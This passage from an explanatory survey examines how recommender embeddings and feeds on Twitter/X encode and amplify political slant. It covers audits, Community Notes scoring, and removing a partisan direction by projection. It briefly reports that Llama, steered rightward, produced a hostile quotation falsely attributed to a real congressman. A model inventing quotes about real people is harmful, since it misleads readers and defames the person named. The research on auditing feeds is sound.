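Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model stores partisanship in several dimensions, but the gap can't show that, because the fitted direction is also a single direction. The gap more likely arises because subtracting averages gives too much weight to traits that vary a lot, as described earlier. There may still be several dimensions. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that a single axis can confuse different political concepts, and they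 use several.

Researchers can also add the direction to a language model's activations while it writes, which they can't do with a follow graph. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, pushing harder to the right made essays more conservative, with correlations of 0.61 for one model and about 0.4 for the other two. Tam pushed Llama to the left, and it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When pushed to the right, it produced a hostile quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman, which Tam could not trace to him. Its advice on which car to buy barely changed. The direction affects what the model writes about at least some subjects, which is a reason to audit language models that choose posts for feeds.

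Removing the direction didn't reliably make the text neutral. Without it, Llama's text described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and still leaned left on repealing Obamacare.

### Reposts

A repost without a comment is probably a clearer sign of agreement than a follow, because people who follow a politician to monitor the other side have little reason to share that politician's posts unchanged.

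Stefanov, Darwish and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Topical Stance and Political Leaning of Media using Tweets*, used reposts to find out who shares which news outlets. For each of eight disputed topics, including gun control and vaccines, they took the 1,000 most active users and grouped them by whose posts they retweeted. They kept the two largest groups and trained a program to assign more users to them. An outlet's score on a topic is

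V = 2a / (a + b) − 1

where a and b are the outlet's shares of everything that each group cites. The formula is equivalent to the one Yang and colleagues used for registered voters, with groups of retweeters in place of the parties.

One viral article can distort such a score. Suppose one group shares ten articles from an outlet 50 times each, the other shares a single article 2,000 times, and both groups share articles equally often overall. The raw counts, 500 and 2,000, give a score of −0.6, which puts the outlet on the second group's side. Stefanov and colleagues replace each article's count with ln(count) + 1. The totals become about 49 and 9, and the score rises to +0.7, which puts the outlet on the side of the group that shares it regularly.

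They then predicted whether Media Bias/Fact Check rates an outlet as left, centre or right. The often-quoted accuracy of 82.6% is for a system that also uses article text, tweet text, and a network of users, hashtags and mentions.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always guessing the most common rating | 43.3% |
| Titles and text of the outlet's articles | 62.2% |
| Stances of the people who share it | 75.2% |
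| Everything except the sharers' stances | 78.1% |
| Everything | 82.6% |

The test left out outlets rated "left-center" or "right-center", which are probably the hardest to classify. They made up 359 of the 806 outlets with a rating.

An outlet whose content is rated as centre can have an audience that leans left or right. Left-wing users were the main sharers of 91 of the 125 such outlets in the data, and right-wing users were the main sharers of 21. The other 13 were in between. On a scale where +1 means that only the left shares an account, Reuters scored 0.55 and C-SPAN 0.28. C-SPAN's audience also leans slightly left in Shore and colleagues' follow data.

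*Retweet-BERT* (Jiang, Ren and Ferrara, 2022) classifies users' political leaning from their retweets and profile descriptions. The model first learns to give similar vectors to the profiles of people who retweet each other, then trains on users with known leanings. It reached F1 scores of 0.96 on a 2020 Twitter dataset about COVID-19 and 0.97 on one about that year's American election. On the same datasets, the best model that used only profiles scored 0.93 and 0.91, and a model that used only the retweet network scored 0.95 and 0.88.

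The known leanings came from political hashtags in profiles and from the AllSides ratings of the outlets that users shared. Only users with a clear leaning received a label (34% of users in the COVID-19 data), and the F1 scores cover only those users. The evaluation is also partly circular, because retweeting a news outlet's account could both determine a user's label and count as a link in the network. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 users by hand, agreed with the label for 96 and found the other four unclear. The labels are therefore good, but the high F1 scores don't measure how well the model handles people with mixed habits.

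Both studies were done when Twitter data was easy to collect. X still publishes users' ratings of notes in its fact-checking programme, along with the code that processes them.

### Ratings

The programme is Community Notes. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then decides which notes appear publicly. Its core, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes it, predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

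rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n are single numbers learned from the ratings, and their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign. X shows a note if its i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing and right-wing raters have factors of −1 and +1. If the left rates a note 1 and the right rates it 0, the model fits this with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5, and the note stays hidden. This remains true if nine of its ten raters are left-wing, though its average rating is then 0.9. If both sides rate a note 1, it gets i_n = 0.8 and f_n = 0, and X shows it. (These figures leave out the penalties that the real algorithm puts on large values.)

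The factor that X's algorithm learns from Community Notes ratings closely resembles Barberá's scale, but ratings include disapproval, which follows don't. The algorithm receives no party labels, so calling the factor "left-right" is an interpretation that researchers would need to confirm by comparing it with party membership or follow-based positions. One factor may also be too few. X uses only one to avoid overfitting, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a single dimension can fit legislators' votes well just because parties vote as blocs, even if members disagree about several separate issues.

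Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone cannot determine all of the following numbers together: reviewers' positions, notes' leanings and notes' quality. In their example, reviewers at −0.5, 0 and 2 rate two notes. Note A leans left (−1) and has quality 0.8, and note B leans right (+1) and has quality 0.6. Subtracting 1 from every reviewer's position and adding each note's leaning to its quality gives a second solution that fits the same ratings.

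| | Reviewers' positions | Quality of A | Quality of B | Ratings of A | Ratings of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |
| Shifted | −1.5, −1, 1 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

Both solutions produce the same ratings, but a different note is better in each. An algorithm that receives only the ratings cannot determine which solution is right, because that depends on which reviewer counts as neutral.

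Gamba and colleagues list every change that leaves the ratings the same. Besides this shift, the changes are moving all the notes along the scale, stretching the scale, reversing it and adding constants. Each change either keeps the raters in the same order or reverses it. A researcher can therefore use the ratings to learn that one user is to the left of another, but not that either is a centrist. Barberá's model has the same limitation, so he sets the average user's position to 0.

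Community Notes fills it with its penalties on large values. Gamba and colleagues show that, if quality is unrelated to leaning, these put the neutral point part of the way from true neutrality to the average reviewer. In the simplest version of their formula, with equal numbers of notes and reviewers and only a small average leaning, the fraction is

1 / (1 + κ)

where κ is the penalty on note quality divided by the penalty on reviewers' positions. It is a half for equal penalties. X's penalties are 0.15 and 0.03, so κ is 5 and the fraction is a sixth. A left-leaning pool of reviewers would thus still favour left-leaning notes, but less than under equal penalties. The researchers tested the theory on simulated ratings and not on real notes, and X's full system has further filters.

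The penalties also pull the factors of raters with few ratings towards zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) observes that these raters then look like neutral evaluators, whose opinions matter most to a note's score. Someone with a factor of zero may therefore be a moderate or just new.

### Comparing sources for one outlet

Each method has its own zero, so the first step in comparing several placements of the same newspaper is to find a few well-known outlets that all the methods cover and check whether the newspaper falls between the same neighbours each time.

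Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when their sources are more independent. If *PRISM*, AllSides and an audience score based on Retweet-BERT all place a newspaper on the right, the three results may come from the same AllSides rating. A language model's rating adds little, since its training data probably included descriptions of the newspaper's reputation. Agreement between follows, the party registration of people who share the newspaper's links and a blind review of its articles would be much stronger evidence, because each could easily have given a different result.

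Disagreement is often more informative, and the pattern suggests where to look.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Followers lean right, articles look neutral | Its readers share a region or age group that votes conservative | Have people rate articles without seeing the outlet's name |
| Reposts place it further out than follows | Opponents follow it but don't pass its articles on | Read the comments that opponents add when they share it |
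| Its sharers change sides between topics | Each side picks the articles that suit it | Score articles separately |
| Text and audience point in opposite directions | The text score confuses the subject with the opinion | Compare articles on the same event from several outlets |

The news site The Hill fits the third pattern. Media Bias/Fact Check rated it "left-center", and in Stefanov and colleagues' data mostly left-wing users shared it. But in the debate about racism and the police, right-wing users shared one of its videos 2,398 times because the video defended Trump against charges of racism.

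Two measures of sharing can also disagree. Eady and colleagues place Reuters in the centre, based on which politicians share its stories, while Stefanov and colleagues place it on the left, based on which active Twitter users do. Both can be right because they measure different groups of people. To predict which users a follow-based recommender would send to Reuters, a researcher should use its position in the follow graph, even if every other measure disagrees. Finding out whether Reuters favours one side in its reporting requires reading the articles.

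## Does a partisan direction in the embedding change what people are shown?

An embedding can encode political slant without making the feed favour one side, so researchers have to examine the feed itself to find out whether it does. Most researchers who have done this on Twitter and X found that the algorithmic feed boosts right-wing content more than left-wing content. They disagree about why, and very few of their studies can trace the result to an embedding.

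### One overall figure, several possible causes

Suppose a feed has one free slot for each user, and the system fills it with either a left-wing or a right-wing post. Let the chance of a right-wing post be

P(right-wing post) = logistic(kθ + b)

where θ is −1 for left-wing users and +1 for right-wing users. The number k measures how heavily the ranking relies on the partisan axis. The number b is any advantage that right-wing posts have with every user, for example because more of them are videos. The table shows the share of slots that go to right-wing posts. The two camps are equally large except in the last row.

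| System | Left-wing users | Right-wing users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis only (k = 1.4, b = 0) | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Advantage only (k = 0, b = 0.4) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Axis and advantage (k = 1.4, b = 0.4) | 27% | 86% | 56% |
| Axis only, with 60% right-wing users | 20% | 80% | 56% |

In the first two rows, encoded slant and outcome bias occur separately. The 56% share appears twice, once because right-wing posts have an advantage with all users and once because the platform has more right-wing users. Auditors can distinguish these causes by splitting users by their politics, but not from the overall share alone.

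The axis also reduces the advantage of right-wing posts. They get 60% of slots when the ranking ignores politics but 56% when it relies on politics, because politics then nearly determines what fills most slots.

### Choosing a baseline

The usual measure of outcome bias compares a ranked feed with a chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, define the amplification of a group's posts as

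amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw any of the posts) / (share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

If 12% of people with a ranked feed and 5% of people with a chronological feed saw a party's posts, the party's amplification is 140%. The chronological baseline has its own slant, because accounts that post more often take up more of the feed.

A user's chronological feed contains no posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it can't serve as a baseline when the algorithm recommends them. Some auditors therefore create partisan test accounts, along with a few that follow a politically balanced list of accounts, and compare what the two groups are shown. Randomised experiments assign real users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed, which lets researchers measure changes in what people do and believe as well as in what they see.

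### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. They tracked posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

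Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart. In Canada, reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

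When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, the link with party disappeared. Both results can hold at once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 users in chronological feeds and 20 in ranked ones, an amplification of 100%. In one party, the two politicians always reach different people, so the party's reach rises from 20 to 40. In the other, they reach different people in chronological feeds but the same 20 people in ranked ones, so the party's reach stays at 20 and its amplification is zero.

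The party gap may therefore depend on how much the audiences of a party's politicians overlap. An embedding that matched all of one party's politicians to the same small cluster of users would produce a gap like this, though Huszár and colleagues didn't examine the embedding vectors.

They also measured the amplification of links to American news outlets. With AllSides ratings, partisan outlets were amplified more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the partisan left was amplified less than most other groups, at 10.5%. The feeds were the same, so such results depend partly on who rated the outlets.

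The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds. Twitter also used earlier results from the experiment to adjust its ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the experiment.

### Bots that behave at random

An experiment from the previous year seems to contradict Twitter's. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, ran 15 automated accounts from July to December 2019. Each bot started by following one news outlet, from The Nation on the left to Breitbart on the right, and ten random accounts connected to it. The bots then followed, liked and shared at random under the same rules. They compared the politics of the posts in each bot's feed with the politics of what its friends had posted, and found no strong or consistent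 difference.

The findings mostly don't contradict each other. The bots read their feeds through Twitter's API, which didn't supply the personalised ranking, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate it. Without ranking, a feed should look much like what a user's friends post.

Bots that started on the left still drifted towards the centre, while those that started with Breitbart stayed on the right and shared increasingly partisan posts. Since the bots had no opinions, the drift must have come from the accounts they met. Friends can evidently move a user's feed left or right without a ranking algorithm.

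One of the study's two political measures was itself an embedding. The researchers trained vectors for 54,533 hashtags and scored each by its position between #voteblue and #votered. The other measure scored links to websites according to which registered voters shared them. The differences between the bots' feeds and their friends' posts were small and depended on the measure. By the hashtag measure, the right-wing bots' feeds were slightly more centrist than their friends' posts. By the link measure, the main discrepancy was a leftward shift for the bots in the centre.

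### A simulation that splits users by their politics

Twitter's researchers calculated amplification over each country's whole population, so their results leave open whether the ranking favoured the right for everyone or showed people more of their own side. *Auditing the audits* (2024) describes a French simulation that can distinguish between these possibilities.

The researchers trained a program to predict likes and retweets, using data that 739 volunteers donated through a browser plug-in. Among its most influential inputs was the similarity between a post's author and the authors whose posts the user had recently liked or retweeted, measured with an embedding built from 1.58 billion follow links among 4.1 million accounts. The researchers then simulated two weeks of feeds for 6,363 real French accounts, once with friends' posts ranked by the predicted chance of a like or retweet and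 once with them in chronological order.

Over all users, the results resembled Twitter's. Ranking favoured the right, and posts by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6% more often than in the chronological version. But the pattern depended on users' own politics. Far-left users saw 42.2% more posts by Communist members and 30.8% fewer by members of Emmanuel Macron's centrist party. In general, the further a politician was from the user politically, the less the ranking amplified that politician's posts.

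A ranking rule that favours every user's own side could still favour the right overall, for example if opponents who follow politicians they dislike make up a larger share of the left's audience. Suppose ranking shows users 50% more posts from their own side and 20% fewer from the other. In chronological feeds, left-wing politicians get 20 views from their own side and 20 from opponents, while right-wing politicians get 20 from their own side and 5 from opponents. Ranking raises the left's views from 40 to 30 + 16 = 46, a gain of 15%, and the right's from 25 to 30 + 4 = 34, a gain of 36%. The simulation doesn't establish that this happened in France.

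One large exception was that far-left users saw far more posts from some far-right politicians, up to 102.4% more for politicians at 9 on the 0-to-10 left-right scale. Both groups are hostile to elites, so they are close on the second dimension of French politics. An auditor who measured only left-right position might mistake this for a bias towards the far right.

The choice between counting people and counting posts can also reverse a result. Ranking reduced the number of far-left users who saw any posts from La France Insoumise by 9.7%, but led far-left users to see 34.4% more of the party's posts overall. Twitter's measure counts people, so it would have shown only the decrease.

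The simulated feeds contained only posts from friends, whereas Twitter's also included recommended posts from strangers. The simulation shows that a system with no preference for either party could produce much of the tilt that Twitter reported, but it doesn't show that Twitter's system worked that way. Later studies of X suggest that matching users to their own side is only part of the explanation.

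### X before and during the 2024 election

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analysed the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans. Other researchers had recorded each person's two feeds at the same time in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Because 77% of the participants leaned left, Efstratiou and colleagues matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar participants who leaned left. They classed accounts as left or right by which participants followed them, so the labels measure the slant of an account's audience.

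Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones did, whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Musk's account reached 94 of the matched participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The left-right gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style, such as how agitating the posts were.

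The controls help to explain the gap, but the gap still affects what people see. If ranking rewards accounts that Musk replies to, and these are mostly on the right, the right still gets more reach. The explanation matters for the embedding because none of these factors is a user's position on a partisan axis. The ranked feeds were also less sorted by party. Assortativity, which here measures how far people on the same side see the same accounts, was 0.15 in the chronological feeds and 0.06 in the ranked ones. Heavy reliance on a partisan axis should have raised it.

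For Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, the researchers ran 120 test accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts from their "For You" feeds. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning outlets and leading Democrats, thirty followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, thirty followed a balanced mixture and thirty followed nobody. None of them liked or shared anything. The researchers looked at recommended posts from accounts that the test accounts didn't follow, and calculated

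amplification = (E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1

where E is how often an author appears per 1,000 posts, with more weight for posts near the top. An author who appears three times per 1,000 for left-leaning accounts and once for balanced accounts has an amplification of 100%. The added 1s avoid division by zero, but they also shrink the figure for authors who rarely appear. An author who goes from 0.1 to 0.3 has also tripled in frequency, yet gets only 18%.

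Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more of their own side and less of the other. Among the authors that ranking amplified, the average was 36.8% for left-leaning accounts and 30.3% for right-leaning ones. Accounts that followed nobody saw more of right-leaning authors, who made up 30.2% of their exposure to the 20 most frequent authors, compared with 12.9% for left-leaning authors. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%.

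In the formula at the start of this section, the partisan accounts reveal k and the accounts without follows reveal b. The latter had no political follows for the system to use, so a position on a partisan axis can't easily explain their right-leaning feeds. Ye and colleagues mention trending topics and default settings as possible influences. Right-wing authors may also have posted more, or more popular, material in the weeks around Donald Trump's victory. The researchers compared the two sides with each other, not with the supply of posts.

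Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used more active test accounts in the same month. A language model controlled each of the 1,120 accounts, reading posts and deciding whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Fourteen fixed personas, drawn from census data and a survey-based typology of American voters, determined the accounts' politics and behaviour.

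Compared with the "Following" feed, "For You" amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It also suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning accounts. If ranking only matched posts to users, left-leaning accounts should have seen fewer right-leaning posts.

This looks inconsistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that left-leaning accounts saw less of the right. Much of the difference probably comes from the baselines. Any advantage that right-wing posts have with everyone also affects what balanced accounts see, so dividing by those accounts' exposure mostly cancels that advantage and leaves the effect of personalisation. A comparison with the "Following" feed includes both the advantage and the effect of personalisation. The accounts also behaved differently, and Ye and colleagues counted only posts from strangers.

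Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location visible to X while keeping an account's behaviour the same. The average effects were close to zero, but individual personas showed significant effects about twice as often as expected by chance. X's system apparently responds to these details differently depending on the rest of the account, which makes it harder to attribute any one result to a single direction in an embedding.

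### Effects on opinions and follows

The strongest evidence that X's feed has political effects comes from a randomised experiment with real users. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 Americans to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

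Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. An index of all the policy and current-events questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

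People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed had already changed whom they followed, and turning the ranking off doesn't undo those follows. Among people who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of those who moved would also have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

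A subset of participants recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The results show how much the baseline matters:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

X's ranked feed favoured the right compared with its chronological feed, although it still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Measured against an equal split, X would seem to favour the left, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because most of the liberal posts came from people's own choices of whom to follow.

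The results by party support the idea that right-wing posts had a general advantage. Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. But among posts by activists, ranking more strongly boosted those from the user's own side.

The experiment didn't examine how the ranking works internally, so it can't show whether a partisan direction played any part. It does provide evidence for one part of the feedback loop described earlier, since the recommendations changed whom people followed. In an embedding trained afterwards, people who had started following conservative activists would move slightly to the right on the axis, partly because of what the platform had shown them.

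### Replies and personal values

"Matching the user" can mean matching what people believe or what they react to, and the two can conflict. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values in September and October 2024 and recorded their feeds. They used a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and had a language model identify which of these each post expressed.

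Posts from accounts that people followed tended to express the followers' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302, but the posts that ranking promoted tended to express different ones. The average correlation between people's values and the amplified values was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a repeat study, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

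Epstein and colleagues suspect that ranking shows Democrats more conservative content because of their replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied to posts that slightly contradicted theirs. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could therefore be shown more of them, even if the ranking has no built-in preference for conservatives.

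The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 replies. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports Epstein's own caution that the cause may be Democrats arguing more with posts they dislike, or simply X having more right-wing content.

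The study also measures something broader than partisan slant, since a post can praise tradition without mentioning politics. Ranking amplified posts expressing values such as tradition and security and demoted posts expressing caring, which may favour Republicans.

### When a language model does the ranking

The tilt is different when the ranking system reads posts and knows nothing about the user. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, random sets of 100 posts and asked them to pick the best ten. The researchers varied the instructions, for example asking for the most informative or the most engaging posts, and collected 540,000 selections from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit posts.

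For the Twitter posts, the researchers used two other language models to infer each author's politics, mainly from profile descriptions. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts and right-leaning authors 43.4%, with most of the rest unclassified. On average, the models that selected posts raised the left's share by 9.0 points and cut the right's by 4.2 points. Right-leaning authors still wrote about 39% of the selected posts and left-leaning authors about 27%, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the change when they describe it as inverting the platform's political composition.

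The models saw only the text of the posts, without names, profiles or follower counts, so the tilt must come from the content. The researchers found that the models' choices depended most on how polarising a post was, its topic and its toxicity. For instance, left-leaning authors might have written more about news and social issues, which the models preferred to posts about daily life. Asking the models for popular posts almost eliminated the tilt.

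These models date from the winter of 2025–26 and had no information about the reader, so the figures can't predict what a personalised feed would show today. The study is still a counterexample to the idea that recommenders always favour the right. The direction of the slant depends on the signals a system uses, and a system that learns from replies may lean differently from one that evaluates text.

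Pagan and colleagues also cite reports that Grok, X's language model, was ranking the "Following" feed by November 2025. If so, future auditors can't treat "Following" as a chronological baseline, as several of the studies above did.

### Which studies test the embedding

Most of these researchers compared a feed's inputs with its outputs and had no access to the vectors in between. The table sorts the evidence by what it can show about a follow embedding.

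| Study | What the researchers could observe | Connection to a follow embedding |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the audits* | Every step of a simulated feed | An embedding is one of the ranking's inputs |
| Ye and colleagues | Feeds of accounts that only follow | Follows are the main political signal, but the vectors are hidden |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Suggestions in "Who to follow" | They reconstructed vectors but didn't test whether the list favours a side |
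| Huszár and colleagues, Efstratiou and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds of real users | None, outputs only |
| Morosini and colleagues | Feeds of AI-controlled accounts | None, outputs only |
| Chen and colleagues | Feeds without personalised ranking | None, though a hashtag embedding measured the slant |
| Pagan and colleagues | Language models' choices | None, since the models had no follow data |

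Ye and colleagues' partisan accounts provide the best evidence from a live platform that follows alone can change which strangers' posts people see. The two sides' accounts differed systematically only in whom they followed, and their recommendations differed in the expected direction. But as with the "Who to follow" suggestions, a simple friends-of-friends rule could have produced this result without an embedding. The simulation's ranking does use an embedding, but the program also uses the overlap between the user's friends and the author's friends, which carries much of the same political information.

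Evidence about the "Who to follow" list would be more valuable, because that is the most likely place for follow vectors to be used. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which some test accounts expanded their networks by using the list and others ignored it. The accounts that ignored it ended up in more uniform networks. Even if the list uses a partisan direction, it may separate people less than their ordinary ways of finding accounts do.

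None of these designs changes only the embedding. To do that, a researcher needs a working recommender whose vectors they can edit, so that they can remove the partisan direction and compare the recommendations before and after.

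## Can the political information be removed, and does the law require it?

Both French research teams have made this kind of edit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed the left-right direction from their reconstruction of X's embedding, and Faverjon and colleagues weakened the two political components of the recommender they had trained on shared links. Both edits changed the suggestions politically, but in opposite ways, and the loss of accuracy depended on the users and the measure examined. It is less clear whether European law requires platforms to do anything similar, because it is debatable whether an unlabelled direction among hundreds counts as political data.

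### Subtracting the axis

The usual way to remove a direction from an embedding is projection. If w is the partisan axis, scaled to length 1, each vector v becomes

v′ = v − (v · w) w

The inner product v · w is the account's position along the axis, so the formula subtracts that part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the earlier example, the Democrats were at (−2, 1) and (0, 3), the Republicans were at (1, 7) and (3, 5), and the axis was (0.6, 0.8). The Republican at (3, 5) has a position of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 along the axis. Subtracting 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.48, 0.36). After the same subtraction for every account, all four lie on a line at right angles to the axis. The Democrats are at 2.2 and 1.8 on that line, and the Republicans are at 3.4 and 0.6. Both parties average 2.0, so a regression on party shows no difference between them.

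One pass is enough here because accounts within each party are equally spread out in both coordinates. Suppose instead that the second coordinate varies twice as widely, with the Democrats at (−2, 0) and (0, 4) and the Republicans at (1, 8) and (3, 4). The party averages are the same as before, but regression now gives the direction (3, 1). The table shows the accounts' positions after that direction is removed.

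| | Equal spread | Unequal spread |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.2 and 1.8 | 0.6 and 3.8 |
| Republicans | 3.4 and 0.6 | 7.3 and 2.8 |
| Gap between party averages | 0 | 2.8 |

In the second case, the removal reduces the embedding's correlation with party only from 0.87 to 0.59. Regression gives little weight to noisy coordinates, as explained earlier, so the party information in them survives, and an embedding with 256 numbers has many such coordinates.

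Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore repeat the procedure. They find the direction that best predicts users' left-right positions, subtract it from every vector, and do the same with what remains until the best correlation falls below 0.194, the cut-off from their shuffling test. That cut-off assumes 256 dimensions, but each pass removes one, and the best correlation expected by chance is lower with fewer dimensions. After 100 passes, the cut-off should be about 0.16, so keeping it at 0.194 could end the procedure slightly early.

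The method comes from attempts to remove gender from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose gender test inspired the work on partisan words, also proposed setting the gender component of supposedly neutral words to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg objected that this mostly hid the bias, since stereotypically female words still lay close to one another. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the repeated version of the method in *Null It Out* (2020).

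Repetition isn't always necessary. In the example with unequal spread, removing the direction between the party averages, (3, 4), makes the averages equal in one pass, and regression then finds no direction that predicts party. Although (3, 4) predicts party less well than (3, 1), it is the better direction to remove. It also preserves more of the embedding, because each extra pass destroys some information unrelated to politics.

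### What survives the subtraction

Both versions remove only information that a linear classifier can detect. In the first column of the table, the Democrats' values are close to 2 and the Republicans' values are far from it on either side. A rule that labels an account Republican if its value is more than 1 away from 2 still classifies all four accounts correctly.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge this limit but argue that removing linear information is enough in practice, because X's recommender works with inner products. Each score is indeed a linear function of the user's vector, but the recommender then selects the highest scores, which is a nonlinear step.

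Suppose that after the removal, the left consists of environmentalists at (1, 0) and trade unionists at (−1, 0), and the right of farmers at (0, 1) and business owners at (0, −1). Both sides average (0, 0), so no left-right direction remains. Yet an environmentalist scores 1 with other environmentalists, 0 with farmers and business owners, and −1 with trade unionists. The top suggestions for members of each group all come from that same group, so everyone still gets suggestions only from their own side.

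Real groups are less tidy, but the example shows that the suggestions can still depend on politics even if researchers can't find the axis afterwards. Researchers therefore have to examine the suggestions themselves.

### Results with accounts

For each of their 26,509 users, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ranked everyone in the study whom the user did not already follow and kept the top 50. They did this once with the original vectors and once with the edited ones.

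Political diversity, measured as the standard deviation of the suggested accounts' left-right positions, rose by a Cohen's d of 0.477 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread). If the diversity scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average user's new list was more diverse than about 68% of the original lists.

The researchers conclude that the suggestions stayed about as relevant as before. The topics the newly suggested accounts posted about had a similarity of 0.948 to those of the original suggestions, where 1 means identical. The match between a user's interest in news and that of the suggested accounts barely changed (d = −0.009).

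Topic is a coarse measure of relevance, though, because the program that classified the posts uses 19 topics, one of which covers all news and social concerns. If a supporter of La France Insoumise gets recommendations for members of the Rassemblement National instead of left-wing politicians, the topic is still news, but the user may not want to follow them.

Another of their tests suggests a larger loss. On real suggestions held out from training, the edited vectors carried 20.6% less information about whether X had shown a given account to a given user. This test measures agreement with X's choices, not what users want, so it may overstate the loss to users. The two kinds of measure leave a wide range for the true loss.

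Removing left-right position changed the suggestions more than removing any other trait, which is good evidence that left-right position affects the ranking in this reconstruction. X's real list may change less, because editing the vectors would not affect any suggestions that come from a simple friends-of-friends rule.

### Results with websites

Faverjon and colleagues could edit a complete recommender, although a much simpler one. They multiplied its left-wing and right-wing components by (1 − α), for both users and websites, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The score multiplies each user component by the matching website component, so its political part is multiplied by (1 − α)², which leaves a quarter of it at α = 0.5.

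Suppose a left-wing user has a value of 2 on the left-wing component and 1 on a component for mainstream news. A left-wing site has 2 and 0.2 on the same components, and a mainstream newspaper has 0.3 and 3. Taking the dot product with the user's vector, the left-wing site initially scores 4.2 and the newspaper 3.6. At α = 0.5, which halves the left-wing component of all three vectors, the newspaper scores 3.15 and the left-wing site 1.2. At α = 1, which removes that component entirely, they score 3 and 0.2.

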